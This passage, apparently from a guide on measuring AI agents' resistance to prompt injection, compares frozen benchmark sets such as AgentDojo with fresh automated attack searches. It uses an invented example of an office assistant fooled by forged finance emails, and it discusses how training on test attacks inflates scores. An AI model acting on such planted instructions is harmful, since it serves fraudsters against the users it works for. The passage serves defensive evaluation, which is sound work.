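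CAISI's finding about transfer suggests using the most robust agent available as the stand-in, because attacks that beat it should work on many others. If attacks beat only a weak agent, they may fail on every strong one and make them all look safe. However, searching for attacks on a robust agent would take longer and find fewer. Using stand-ins from several developers would also reduce the advantage that any one developer's models get from being unlike the stand-in.

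### How frozen sets age and leak

In the AutoRedClaw tests, attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded no more than 1% of the time on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn. In a set of 629 cases, 1% is about six successful attacks. If two attacks succeed against one agent and six against another, their order could easily reverse in another run, so the test can no longer rank strong agents.

Li and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are out of date, which is true of the standard attacks, but the environments may still be useful. AutoDojo uses the simulated mailboxes and bank accounts of the same two benchmarks and gets much higher ASRs by rewriting the planted text. Its tests also include older models, so they don't show how the newest ones would do. Even so, a tester who already has a working environment should try replacing its attacks before building a new environment.

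An attack can also stop working because a model has trained on it. AgentDyn focuses on slightly older models and says that many newer ones had probably seen AgentDojo's standard attack in training. Developers would have to disclose their training data to confirm this. If so, the newer models do resist that attack, but their low attack success rates reveal little about their resistance to attacks with different wording.

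A tester can check for this by rewording the attacks while keeping the goal, the location and the basic trick the same. For the office assistant, the tester would write a new forged message from the finance department that reuses none of the original sentences. If the ASR rose from 1% to 20%, the assistant would have learned to recognise the wording rather than the deception.

### Using a frozen set and a fresh search together

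A frozen set is good at showing whether a new version still has old weaknesses, and a fresh search is good at finding new ones. Bousetouane notes that red teaming is often episodic, and that the same attacks may not be tried on later versions unless somebody turns them into reusable tests. For the office assistant, a company could combine the two as follows:

1. Run the frozen set on every new version of the model or harness, with several runs of each attack.
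2. Before each major release, run a fresh search on the old and new versions, using the same attacking model, budget and judge.
3. Replay every successful attack from a clean state and have a person check a sample.
4. Group the confirmed attacks by technique and keep a few examples of each.
5. Add these to the frozen set under a new version number, and hold some back from the people who train or configure the assistant.

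Suppose the company updates the assistant and gets these invented results:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen attacks that succeeded | 60 of 200 (30%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Goals reached by a fresh search within ten attempts | 40 of 100 (40%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |
| Goals reached on the first attempt of that search | 15 of 100 | 6 of 100 |

The fresh search suggests that the update stopped most of the known attacks but that a fraudster who keeps trying would succeed almost as often as before. The frozen set alone would have suggested that the update removed five-sixths of the risk. With 100 independent goals per version, the 95% interval for the change in the search's success rate runs from a fall of about 16 percentage points to a rise of about 12. The update may have helped somewhat, but there is no good evidence in these data that it reduced the success of a ten-attempt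 search.

The last row shows that the new version resisted more of the first attempts, so the fraudster usually needed more emails to succeed. The ten-attempt figure does not reflect this improvement, which is useful mainly if failed attempts raise an alarm.

This interpretation is valid only if both searches used the same attacker, as in step 2. A stronger attacking model in the second search could have hidden a real improvement in the assistant.

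Replaying the 38 new attacks on the old version would also help explain the result. If 31 of them worked there, most of the weaknesses were already present and the earlier search had missed them. If only four worked, the update may have introduced new weaknesses while fixing old ones, and the company should look at what else it changed.

Adding the new attacks to the frozen set also changes the score. If the company added all 38 and they worked again, the new version's ASR would rise from 5% (10 of 200) to about 20% (48 of 238), even though the assistant had not changed. The new attacks are biased against this version because the tester selected them for beating it. The company should therefore report results on the original 200 and the additions separately, and rerun earlier versions on the additions if it wants to show a trend.

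The attacks held back in step 5 help detect training on the test. Suppose the developers see half of the new attacks, and the next version resists nearly all of those but still fails against most of the rest. The developers have then trained the assistant to recognise particular attacks, and the frozen ASR will overstate its progress.

The same information would help readers of a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. An ASR for planted instructions is hard to interpret unless the developer reports whether the attacker searched for attacks that work on that version of the model, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the model trained on attacks from the same source. It also matters whether the test covered the model alone or with the filters and permissions that customers will get.
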